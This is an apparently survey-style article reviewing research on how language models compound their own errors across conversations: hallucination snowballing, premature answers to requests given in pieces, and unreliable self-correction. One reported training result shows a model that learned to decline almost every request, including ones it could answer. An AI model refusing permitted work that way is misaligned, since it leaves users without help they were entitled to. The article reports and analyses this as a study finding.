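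A second version of the test used pairs of consecutive false claims and reduced the variance only in the text between them. The second claim was then no longer false in 21% to 60% of cases. But Chakrabarti had selected these pairs because the second claim was false, and a new attempt would sometimes have produced a true claim anyway. For Qwen3-8B, half of the claims that follow a false one are true, and the intervention fixed only 33% to 39%. Both versions used the same random numbers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one different token can change everything after it.

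### Why detectors respond less after the first error

Many methods for detecting hallucinations measure how uncertain a model is. One of them, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same prompt many times and checks whether the answers agree in meaning. Chakrabarti used 25 answers per prompt and recorded whether each supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. A high semantic entropy score means the answers were divided.

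The scores were 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in an answer. These later claims were nearly four times as common (10,900, compared with 2,858), so a detector that works best on the first error could miss most false claims.

Chakrabarti argues that after a model makes a false claim, its uncertainty fades while the risk remains. In the Qwen3 models, half of the initial rise in uncertainty was gone within one token, while the standard deviation of $\delta$ took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to fall by half. But a typical claim in these experiments was about 30 tokens long, so most of the rise in both had probably passed by the end of the next claim. After that, uncertainty settled at 11% to 45% above its earlier level and the standard deviation at no more than 9% above, so the rise that lasts beyond a few tokens is mainly in uncertainty.

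The lower scores may have a simpler explanation than the model becoming more confident. The model writes all 25 answers from scratch, so they don't contain the first false claim unless the model repeats it. If a later claim builds on that error, most of the other answers probably won't mention the subject. The method would record nearly all of them as neither supporting nor contradicting the later claim and give that claim a low score. The detector would still miss the false claim.

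The comparison also includes only false claims. If true claims late in an answer get even lower scores, the detector could still distinguish them from false ones.

### References that return in later turns

To see whether errors also spread from one reply to the next, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a test of three-turn conversations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. The model being tested has to cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge then looks up the sources and checks both that they exist and that they support the claims. (For code, the judge instead looks for packages and functions that don't exist.)

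In the legal, research and medical conversations, the share of false claims tended to rise from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, a rise in a model's error rate caused by having its own earlier errors in its context. As evidence, they counted how many of the false references in the first replies to the research questions reappeared in later turns.

| Model | False references in first reply | Returned later | Share |
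|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Across the seven models, 137 of the 1,860 false references, or about 7%, reappeared. Some of these may not be cases of spread, since a model might give the same wrong reference in a fresh conversation. The count could also miss some of the spread, because it leaves out new false claims that build on an earlier one without repeating the reference.

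In coding, by contrast, models made fewer errors in later turns. Fan and colleagues explain that coding conversations usually begin with a broad request, such as building a program, and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invented code. This is plausible, but changes in the questions could also explain the trend in the other three fields. A follow-up question about a legal case or a research paper may ask for more obscure details, which would raise the error rate even if the model's earlier mistakes had no influence. Researchers could separate the two explanations by correcting the first reply in the conversation history and checking whether later errors decrease.

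Among the 2025 models tested, the more capable ones in each family made fewer false claims, including in follow-up turns. Averaged over the four fields and three turns, the hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. For Anthropic's models, it was 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. The rates are high partly because the questions cover specialized subjects and a claim counts as a hallucination even if its source supports part of it. With web search, the rate for Opus 4.5 fell to 30.2%.

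### False premises in conversations about images

In *MM-Snowball*, the test with images, the false claim comes from the user. The dataset has 4,992 six-turn conversations, and the researchers tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. In the first two turns, the user asks about objects in the picture and their details. In the third, the user asks about something that isn't there, for example why a nonexistent animal is running. The user refers back to the false detail with a word such as "it" in the fourth turn, and asks the model to draw a conclusion from it in the fifth. In the sixth, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again.

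The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each turn for four of the models.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62 | 34 | 51 | 14 | 5 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 35 | 51 | 24 | 11 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 37 | 61 | 59 | 65 | 76 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash fail almost completely by the fifth turn, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 do much better. The researchers conclude that the false conversation history gradually outweighs the visual evidence. The models recover in the sixth turn, which shows that they could still use the image.

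The earlier decline is harder to interpret because each turn asks a different kind of question. Accuracy dropped sharply at the second turn, before the main false premise appeared. Nine of the 11 models did better in the sixth turn than in the first, so the sixth question may be easier. The fifth question also contains the false detail, so a model could accept it from that question alone. Asking the fifth question in a fresh conversation would show how much the earlier turns affect the answer.

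The researchers propose a remedy that doesn't require retraining. If the model seems unsure, the software feeds information from the image back into its middle layers. It also calculates two sets of scores for the next token, one using the whole conversation and one using only the image and the current question. It then combines the sets, giving more weight to the second if the image strongly affects the prediction.

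They report that this greatly reduces the decline, but accuracy barely improves in their own figures. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it rose from 8.60% to 9.15% in the fourth turn and from 3.15% to 3.50% in the fifth, or 11 and seven more correct answers in 2,000 conversations. Without the remedy, the same model reaches 46.9% in the sixth turn, when the user tells it to look again. Perhaps the gain is small because ignoring the conversation history can't remove a false premise that is also in the current question.

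## Answering too early when a request arrives in parts

A model can also introduce false premises itself by filling in details the user hasn't given yet. Premature commitment means giving a full answer while needed information is missing, then keeping that answer's assumptions after the information arrives. An early guess does no lasting harm if the model drops it when the user says more.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) use a school math problem as their example in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

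Now suppose the user spreads the problem over five messages. The user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for the snowball fight, then mentions that the fight is with his sister. In the third message, the user writes that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, in the fourth that he wants 60, and in the fifth that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers after the fourth message will divide 60 by 20 and get 3 hours.

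The fifth message makes that answer wrong, and the model should start the calculation again. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might reason that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, which gives 4.2 hours. But more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours. The model would have to repeat the adjustment forever to reach the right answer:

$$3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-0.4} = 5.$$

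It could also treat the melting as a side remark and simply repeat "3 hours".

That calculation is hypothetical, but Laban and colleagues print a real conversation that went wrong in a similar way. A simulated user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a calorie total, revealing the problem bit by bit. In its first reply, the model made up four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It kept updating these invented details alongside the real ones, and finally gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone instead of the total of 85,000.

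### Cutting up a request

To measure how often this happens, Laban and colleagues took 600 requests from existing tests and cut each one into pieces, which they call shards. GPT-4o proposed the pieces, and the researchers checked and edited them. The first shard always states the general aim, and each of the others adds a detail. The researchers then compared three conditions:

- Full: the model gets the original request in one message.
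- Concatenated: the model gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- Sharded: the model gets at most one shard per turn and replies each time.

The concatenated condition shows whether splitting the request lost or garbled anything. If a model does well there but badly in the sharded condition, the new wording didn't cause the drop.

In the sharded condition, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees the whole request, chooses the shard, or piece of the request, that best fits the conversation so far, and rephrases it. The model being tested isn't told that more details are coming. The researchers read 200 of these conversations and judged about 98% of them valid.

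There were six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, choosing commands for software tools, solving math problems, writing captions for tables, and summarizing about 20 documents with citations. The first four have right and wrong answers, while captions and summaries get a score from 0 to 100. In the first four, the conversation continues until the model answers correctly or the shards run out. The model can therefore try several times, which makes the sharded condition more forgiving in one respect.

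Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They ran every request ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

### How far the scores fell

The table shows the average score over all models, calculated from the paper's results. (Two models have no score for summaries.)

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
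|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Tool commands | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Math problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Scores were lower in the sharded condition than in the full one for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The concatenated scores were nearly as high as the full ones, so the shards contained the necessary information.

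The paper's main figure, an average drop of 39%, is relative, meaning that models kept about 61% of the score they got with the full request. The introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score. In the paper's results, the average score over the six tasks fell by about the same number of points but from a lower level, from 66 to 39.

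To find out what kind of drop this was, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each request. If the scores are $S_1, \dots, S_N$, they define average performance $\bar{P}$, aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S) - \mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one, each averaged over all requests.

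In the paper's example, a model's average score on ten requests falls from 90% to 60%. If the model now always solves six of the requests and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of the requests, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. The real results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, and good and bad runs of the same request were about 50 points apart.

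These measures are crude for tasks with right and wrong answers. A model that solves a request in two to eight of its ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so it could drop from eight successes to two without changing either number. The result therefore means that models can often still solve the request on a good run, not that they have become only slightly worse at it.

Several turns alone don't cause the drop. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, the scores didn't fall. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what the model has already written, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

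### What goes wrong along the way

Laban and colleagues looked through their conversations for causes. On the Python and math tasks, models that made their first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. (On the other tasks, models nearly always answered at once, so there was nothing to compare.)

This is consistent with premature commitment, but it's only a correlation. Models may answer early on requests that are harder for other reasons. The counting method could also exaggerate the difference. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if the researchers counted only the turns that took place, every successful first attempt would fall in the last fifth. The score for late attempts would then be high even if waiting made no difference.

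Answers also grew from one attempt to the next. By the end of a sharded conversation, they were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same request in a single message. Even Python programs that passed all the tests were longer, averaging 850 characters in sharded conversations and 668 when the request came in a single message. Models seem to patch their old answers instead of starting again, as in the 4.2-hour calculation. But since correct programs grew too, the leftover text doesn't always make an answer wrong.

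In the third pattern, the models seem to lose track of the middle of the conversation, which is a different problem from persisting in an error. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, and only 8% each were to documents from the second and third turns. An even spread would give each turn 12.5%.

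Longer replies went with lower scores on five of the six tasks. The exception was the tool task, where the shortest replies did worst. Laban and colleagues sorted the ten runs of each request by the average length of the model's replies. The fifth with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. Differences in difficulty can't explain this gap, because it comes from comparing runs of the same request. The researchers suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. Alternatively, a model that is already confused may write more.

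### Fewer pieces, less randomness and reminders

Laban and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the number of pieces. They divided 31 requests into one to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and dividing the requests further made little difference. So the drop in reliability doesn't depend on a user revealing information unusually slowly.

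Reducing randomness helped much less in sharded conversations than with a single message. When GPT-4o received the full request at once, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, its unreliability was still about 30 when both the model and the simulated user had a temperature of 0. Even at that setting, tiny numerical differences in the hardware can change a token in an early reply, which can change the rest of the conversation.

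The most informative test repeats the user's information. In one version, a final message restates everything the user has said. In another, each message restates everything so far. The table shows average scores on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Restated at the end | Restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
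| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Restating everything in a final message closes about half the gap between the sharded and concatenated scores. That half may come from models failing to combine scattered details. The other half is harder to explain this way, because the final message contains everything the model needs. GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower than when it gets the same information in a new conversation, so something earlier in the conversation must be lowering its score. The model's own wrong answers are the most obvious explanation, but the test doesn't separate their effect from that of the extra length.

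For users, the practical lesson is to start again. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to collect everything the user has said so far and pasting the result into a new conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, automated something similar. A second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, and the assistant saw only that. GPT-5.2's score on the four tasks rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with 91.1% for the original requests. (The paper gives this last figure as 92.7%, but the four task scores average 91.1%.)

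A system that stored the user's facts and looked them up again raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while rewriting raised it to 73.9%. The models apparently had the facts but combined them badly. However, rewriting also hides the model's earlier answers, which may be part of why it works.

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MT-OSC* that repeating everything at each turn is impractical in long chats, because the text keeps growing and the model often answers old questions again when the user asks a new one. They instead had a model condense the conversation in the background, which shortened the history by up to 72% in ten-turn chats. Accuracy on the four tasks rose by 1 to 6 points, but the difference in performance across all ten datasets was not statistically significant.

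### How artificial is the test?

The simulated user never corrects the model's wrong assumptions. Liu and colleagues argue that this accounts for much of the problem, because the model takes the user's next detail as a sign that its guess was right. They also defend early answers as a reasonable strategy, because developers train models to be helpful and many people would rather have a provisional answer than a series of questions.

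Both points have some merit. A real user who read "3 hours" might well reply that the model had forgotten about the melting. But Liu and colleagues go further, arguing that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information to work out what the user wants. That is true of the early turns, and it can explain a wrong first answer. But by the last turn the user has said everything, and models do well when they get the same shards in one message, so missing information can't explain why the last answer is wrong.

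Laban and colleagues think their simulation underestimates the problem because real users can be vaguer and may never supply all the details. They may be right, but real users can also object to a bad answer, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences has the larger effect.

The size of the drop also depends on how researchers run the test. Llama 3.3 70B scored 35% on the sharded database queries in Laban and colleagues' experiment and 77% in Singh and colleagues' baseline, which used requests from the same collection. On the math problems, it scored 62% and 83% in the same two experiments. Because these differences are so large, the 39% figure is best read as a result for one set-up.

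Incomplete requests seem to be common, even if few people cut a request into such neat pieces. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which people hired to pass on a complete request through a chat window gave all of it at once only 34% of the time. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites work by Tack and colleagues in which performance also fell when users changed their minds over several turns, rather than only adding details.

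There is less evidence on how accuracy changes in real chats. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to everyday use with 801 sequences of questions about medicine, finance and law. Each sequence has two to five turns, and the mix of lengths roughly matches that in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. People reviewed and rewrote the questions. The last question in each sequence makes sense on its own, so the researchers could also ask it in a new conversation.

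Most models, in a set that included Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave less accurate final answers after the earlier turns. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to false statements in the model's own earlier replies, while conversation length was more closely linked to wordiness. The result suggests that earlier mistakes can make later answers worse even when the user asks a complete question. It isn't evidence of premature commitment, because nothing was missing from these questions.

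Models newer than those in the original study have the same weakness. GPT-5.2 lost 43 points in Liu and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%, even though the researchers had put the shards into a logical order. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of 14 to 22 points in five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Blanking out the models' earlier replies recovered about 3 points on average.

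### Asking questions and waiting

A model could avoid the problem by asking for the missing information. After the first message about Jay, for example, it could ask how many snowballs he wants and how fast he makes them. Models have tended not to ask. *SeDT* (2026) describes a common pattern, identified by Herlihy and colleagues in 2024, in which the model assumes the most likely meaning and answers immediately. In a study of chat logs cited by Laban and colleagues, Shaikh and colleagues found that people were 15 times as likely as models to ask a follow-up question.

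Telling a model to wait doesn't seem to be enough. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tried instructing models not to answer until they had the whole request, and also tried having a judge block early answers. These methods helped little, and some made the results worse.

Rewards during training have a much larger effect on whether models ask for clarification. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a search assistant correctly recognized when to ask 83% of the time when trained with a reward for choosing the right kind of response, and less than 4% of the time without that reward. Even with the reward, it recognized questions with no answer only 12% of the time.

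Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, applied the idea to sharded conversations. During training, the model earned a reward for a correct final answer when the user supplied every shard, and for declining to answer when the user stopped early. For Qwen3-8B, this training raised the sharded score from 62.6% to 75.1% of the concatenated score. The model also declined to answer 73.4% of incomplete requests, up from 33.5%.

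The results were sensitive to the balance between the two kinds of conversation. The table shows the results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B at different shares of incomplete conversations.

| Incomplete conversations in training | Sharded score as a share of concatenated | Incomplete requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
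| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model better at sharded conversations but even more likely to answer too soon. Adding a small share of incomplete conversations improved its performance and made it less likely to answer too soon. When half of the conversations were incomplete, the model learned to decline almost every request, including those it could have answered.

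The comparison between 0% and 10% is some of the best evidence that answering too early lowers the final score, since the rest of the training was the same. But waiting more doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-8B declined 49.0% of incomplete requests, up from 33.5%, but its sharded score stayed at about 63% of its concatenated score.

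Chen, Wu and Leskovec's training method gives a rough idea of how much waiting can help. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on math conversations in which the assistant puts off answering or asks for a missing detail. This raised its sharded score from 44.7% to 55.6%, closing about 40% of the gap to its concatenated score of 71.5%. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the model now tended to hold back even when it had all the information. A second stage trained it to answer at the end of a sharded conversation as it would if the shards came in one message, which raised the score to 71.7%.

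## Asking a model to check its own answer

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to look at it again. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when the model then revises the answer without outside information about whether it was right. A coding assistant that runs its program and reads the error message has outside information, and so does a model that looks up its claim on the web. The wording of a request can also hint that the answer is wrong, since "find the mistake" implies that there is one.

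Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, defined the term and tested whether models could do it. They concluded that the models of the time could not correct their own reasoning, and that asking them to try usually made their answers worse.

### Two rounds of review in 2023

Huang and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. After the model answered a question, the researchers asked it to review its answer, then to answer again in light of the review. They did this up to twice per question. In the review step, they told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find problems with their answers, but told GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 that their answers could be correct or incorrect.

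| Model | Math: first answer | After one review | After two | Common sense: first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every score was lower after two reviews than before. Some of the drops amount to only a few questions, because every model except GPT-3.5 answered a sample of just 200 questions per set. GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 91.5% to 90.0%, for example, is a difference of three questions. But chance can't explain the results for Llama 2 or GPT-3.5's loss of 34 points on common-sense questions.

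On the math problems, GPT-3.5 ended up with its first answer about three quarters of the time. When the answer changed, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A model can correct its answer and still misidentify its mistake. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each, so she spends $24. GPT-3.5 initially answered $18 because it subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75. On review it got $24, but it described its mistake as stating that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is given in the problem.

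### Why earlier studies found gains

Earlier studies had reported that self-correction raised scores by about 7 points on the same math problems and 15 on the same common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues point out that those researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the model was not asked to revise it and so could not replace it with a wrong one. With this rule, GPT-3.5's score on common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7% instead of falling.

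That gain takes very little skill. The questions have five options, so a model that picked at random among the options it hadn't tried would fix a quarter of its wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. Its accuracy would reach about 88%.

Huang and colleagues found two other problems. First, reviewing an answer takes several calls to the model, so a fair comparison gives the alternative method the same number of calls. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated a math problem, producing nine responses in all, they scored 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2%. The second problem was poor first prompts. In one study, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback step made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the first prompt, the model covered 81.8%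 of the words on its first try, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

According to *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a 2024 survey of this literature by Kamoi and colleagues found that no earlier work had shown a model correcting itself with feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks exceptionally well suited to self-correction.

To correct an answer, a model has to notice the error and then fix it. The title of a 2024 paper by Tyen and colleagues states their finding: *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. Huang and colleagues likewise see judging whether an answer is right as the basic difficulty. But knowing about the error isn't always enough. In the *Feedback Friction* experiments, models kept failing after a second model had explained their mistakes.

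### Do neutral prompts solve the problem?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the prompts and the random sampling were to blame. In their example, a model correctly chose "field" when asked where you can find a snake in tall grass. When then told to find problems with this answer, it reasoned that snakes live in other places too and switched to "tropical forest". When only asked to verify the answer, it kept "field".

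The experiment compared three sets of prompts at a temperature of zero, which means without random sampling. The first set told the model to find problems, the second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third avoided even the words "correct" and "incorrect". The table shows average accuracy over the test sets.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
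|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

So the wording explains much of the damage in three of the four models. The remaining benefit is only 0.6 to 1.1 points. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 each gained one correct answer in 1,221 questions.

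Huang and colleagues had already tried something similar. They set the temperature to zero and asked models to verify whether their answer was correct and explain why. After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy had fallen by half a percentage point on each test set, or one question in 200, but Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on math. Liu and colleagues could object that this prompt contains the word "correct", but if one word can make a useful review harmful, ordinary users can't rely on such reviews.

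Temperature seems to have a less consistent effect than wording. In tests by Liu and colleagues, raising it made GPT-3.5 worse at review but hardly affected GPT-4. They noticed that GPT-3.5 usually gave its verdict before its reasons, while GPT-4 usually gave its reasons first. A verdict given first is more vulnerable to an error in random sampling, and the model can then go on to defend that error, as models did after opening with "Yes" or "No" in the snowballing experiments.

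When GPT-3.5 answered common-sense questions without showing its reasoning, it scored 75.35%. Reviewing its answers lowered the score to 74.77% when the review began with the verdict, and raised it to 75.92% when the review began with the reasons. GPT-3.5 also scored 75.92% when it included its reasoning in the original answer, so the review may only have supplied the missing reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that larger models correct themselves better, because Qwen2.5-14B gained nearly 12 points on average. But its first answers on math were 11 points less accurate than those of the 3B model, even though it is almost five times as large. Something probably went wrong with those first answers, and the review made up for it.

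### The arithmetic of review

Whether review helps depends on three numbers. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $k$ the chance that the model keeps a right answer, and $f$ the chance that it fixes a wrong one. The accuracy after review is

$$a' = ak + (1-a)f.$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. When asked to check its answers, it keeps 90% of the right ones and fixes 20% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 76% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76). It fixes wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones, but it started with four times as many right answers, so it spoils more than it fixes.

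Review helps only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils, so that $(1-a)f > a(1-k)$. Solving for $a$ gives the break-even condition:

$$a < \frac{f}{1-k+f}.$$

In the example the threshold is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%, so review would help a model that started at 60% accuracy and hurt one that started at 80%. As accuracy rises, a model has to fix a larger share of its wrong answers to make up for the right ones it spoils. At 95% accuracy, a model that spoils 1% of its right answers has to fix more than 19% of its wrong ones for review to help.

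Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the same formula over and over. If $k$ and $f$ stay the same, the accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$a_t = L - (k-f)^t\,(L - a_0), \qquad L = \frac{f}{1-k+f}.$$

The limit $L$ is the accuracy at which corrections and new errors balance. The model in the example would fall from 80% to 76%, 73.2% and 71.2%, eventually settling near 67%. Yang and colleagues call $L$ an upper bound, but a model that starts above it moves down toward it. They saw this when they asked Llama 3 8B "Are you sure?" after math problems. The formula also explains the gains from knowing when to stop. That rule sets $k$ to 1, which makes $L$ equal to 1, so any model that sometimes fixes an answer will eventually reach 100% accuracy.

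The predictions closely matched the results of five rounds of real reviews. When the researchers gave Llama 3 8B initial answers whose accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, its final accuracy was about the same each time. But in each round the model received only its latest answer. In an ordinary chat, all the earlier attempts stay in the context, and $k$ and $f$ could change as they accumulate.

A low $f$ doesn't show that seeing the first answer makes the model less likely to find the right one. A model with a 10% chance of solving a hard problem on any attempt will fix about 10% of its wrong answers to such problems even if the first answer has no effect on the second.

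### Results from 2026

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, published results for newer models that make it possible to work out $k$ and $f$. One of their tests gives the model a logical formula and asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies it. Finding such a set is hard, but checking one is easy. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. In the table, the last three columns are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed or stayed the same. (The "Gemini Pro" rows are for Gemini 3 Pro, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

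| Model and test | Before review | After review | Right answers kept ($k$) | Wrong answers fixed ($f$) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH open questions | 28.8% | 31.9% | 76% | 14% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 23% | 12% | 14% |
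| Gemini Pro, logical formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro, BBEH open questions | 80.9% | 82.3% | over 99% | 9% | 95% |
| Gemini Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 97% | 25% | 88% |
| Gemini Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 73% | 16% | 37% |

Review clearly helps with the logical formulas, where a model can test its answer against every condition. Elsewhere the gains are small, and for these two models the changes on the multiple-choice questions and Humanity's Last Exam are not statistically significant. Haiku's gain on that exam is also misleading, because Haiku abandoned more than three quarters of the answers it had right. Its score still rose because it had so few of them.

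Across the BBEH tasks, review helped more where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had rated the answers easier to verify (correlation 0.65). This fits the exception in the survey by Kamoi and colleagues. A general verdict for or against self-correction is therefore probably a mistake.

Stav and colleagues don't compare review with other uses of the same computing power. A reviewed answer took two or three calls to the model, so a majority vote over three separate attempts might have done as well or better. This objection, which Huang and colleagues raised in 2023, still applies.

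### Reviewing in a fresh session

If the earlier conversation biases the review, a reviewer that can't see it should find more errors. Song tested this on 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude also wrote 150 errors to plant in them, five per text. It then reviewed each text under four conditions:

- in the session that produced the text, with the full history
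- in that session again, with the first review visible as well
- in a fresh session, with the text and the original instructions
- in a fresh session, with only the text.

Each condition had three runs. The F1 score in the table combines the other two columns and is high only if both are.

| Review | Reported problems that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
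| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with instructions | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was reliably better than a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review in the same session was too small to rule out chance. Song made a stronger claim in the first version of the paper, after testing only the first run for significance. In that run, the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same session 25.7%. In the second run, the same session did better, scoring 28.6% to the fresh session's 25.0%.

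The result also depends on leaving out one run. Song found that 92% of the problem descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's own output. With that run included, the fresh session would have significantly beaten all three alternatives. Song was right to exclude it and to explain all this in the second version.

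Other features make the comparison hard to interpret. Claude reviewed the Korean texts in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh one. The errors were planted, so it was not defending mistakes it had made while writing. Claude also caught fewer than 30% of the errors in every condition, which matters more to anyone relying on such a review than the gap between conditions.

Song was partly motivated by the self-correction blind spot, the tendency of models to miss errors in their own turn that they would correct in a user's message. The experiment doesn't measure this tendency directly.

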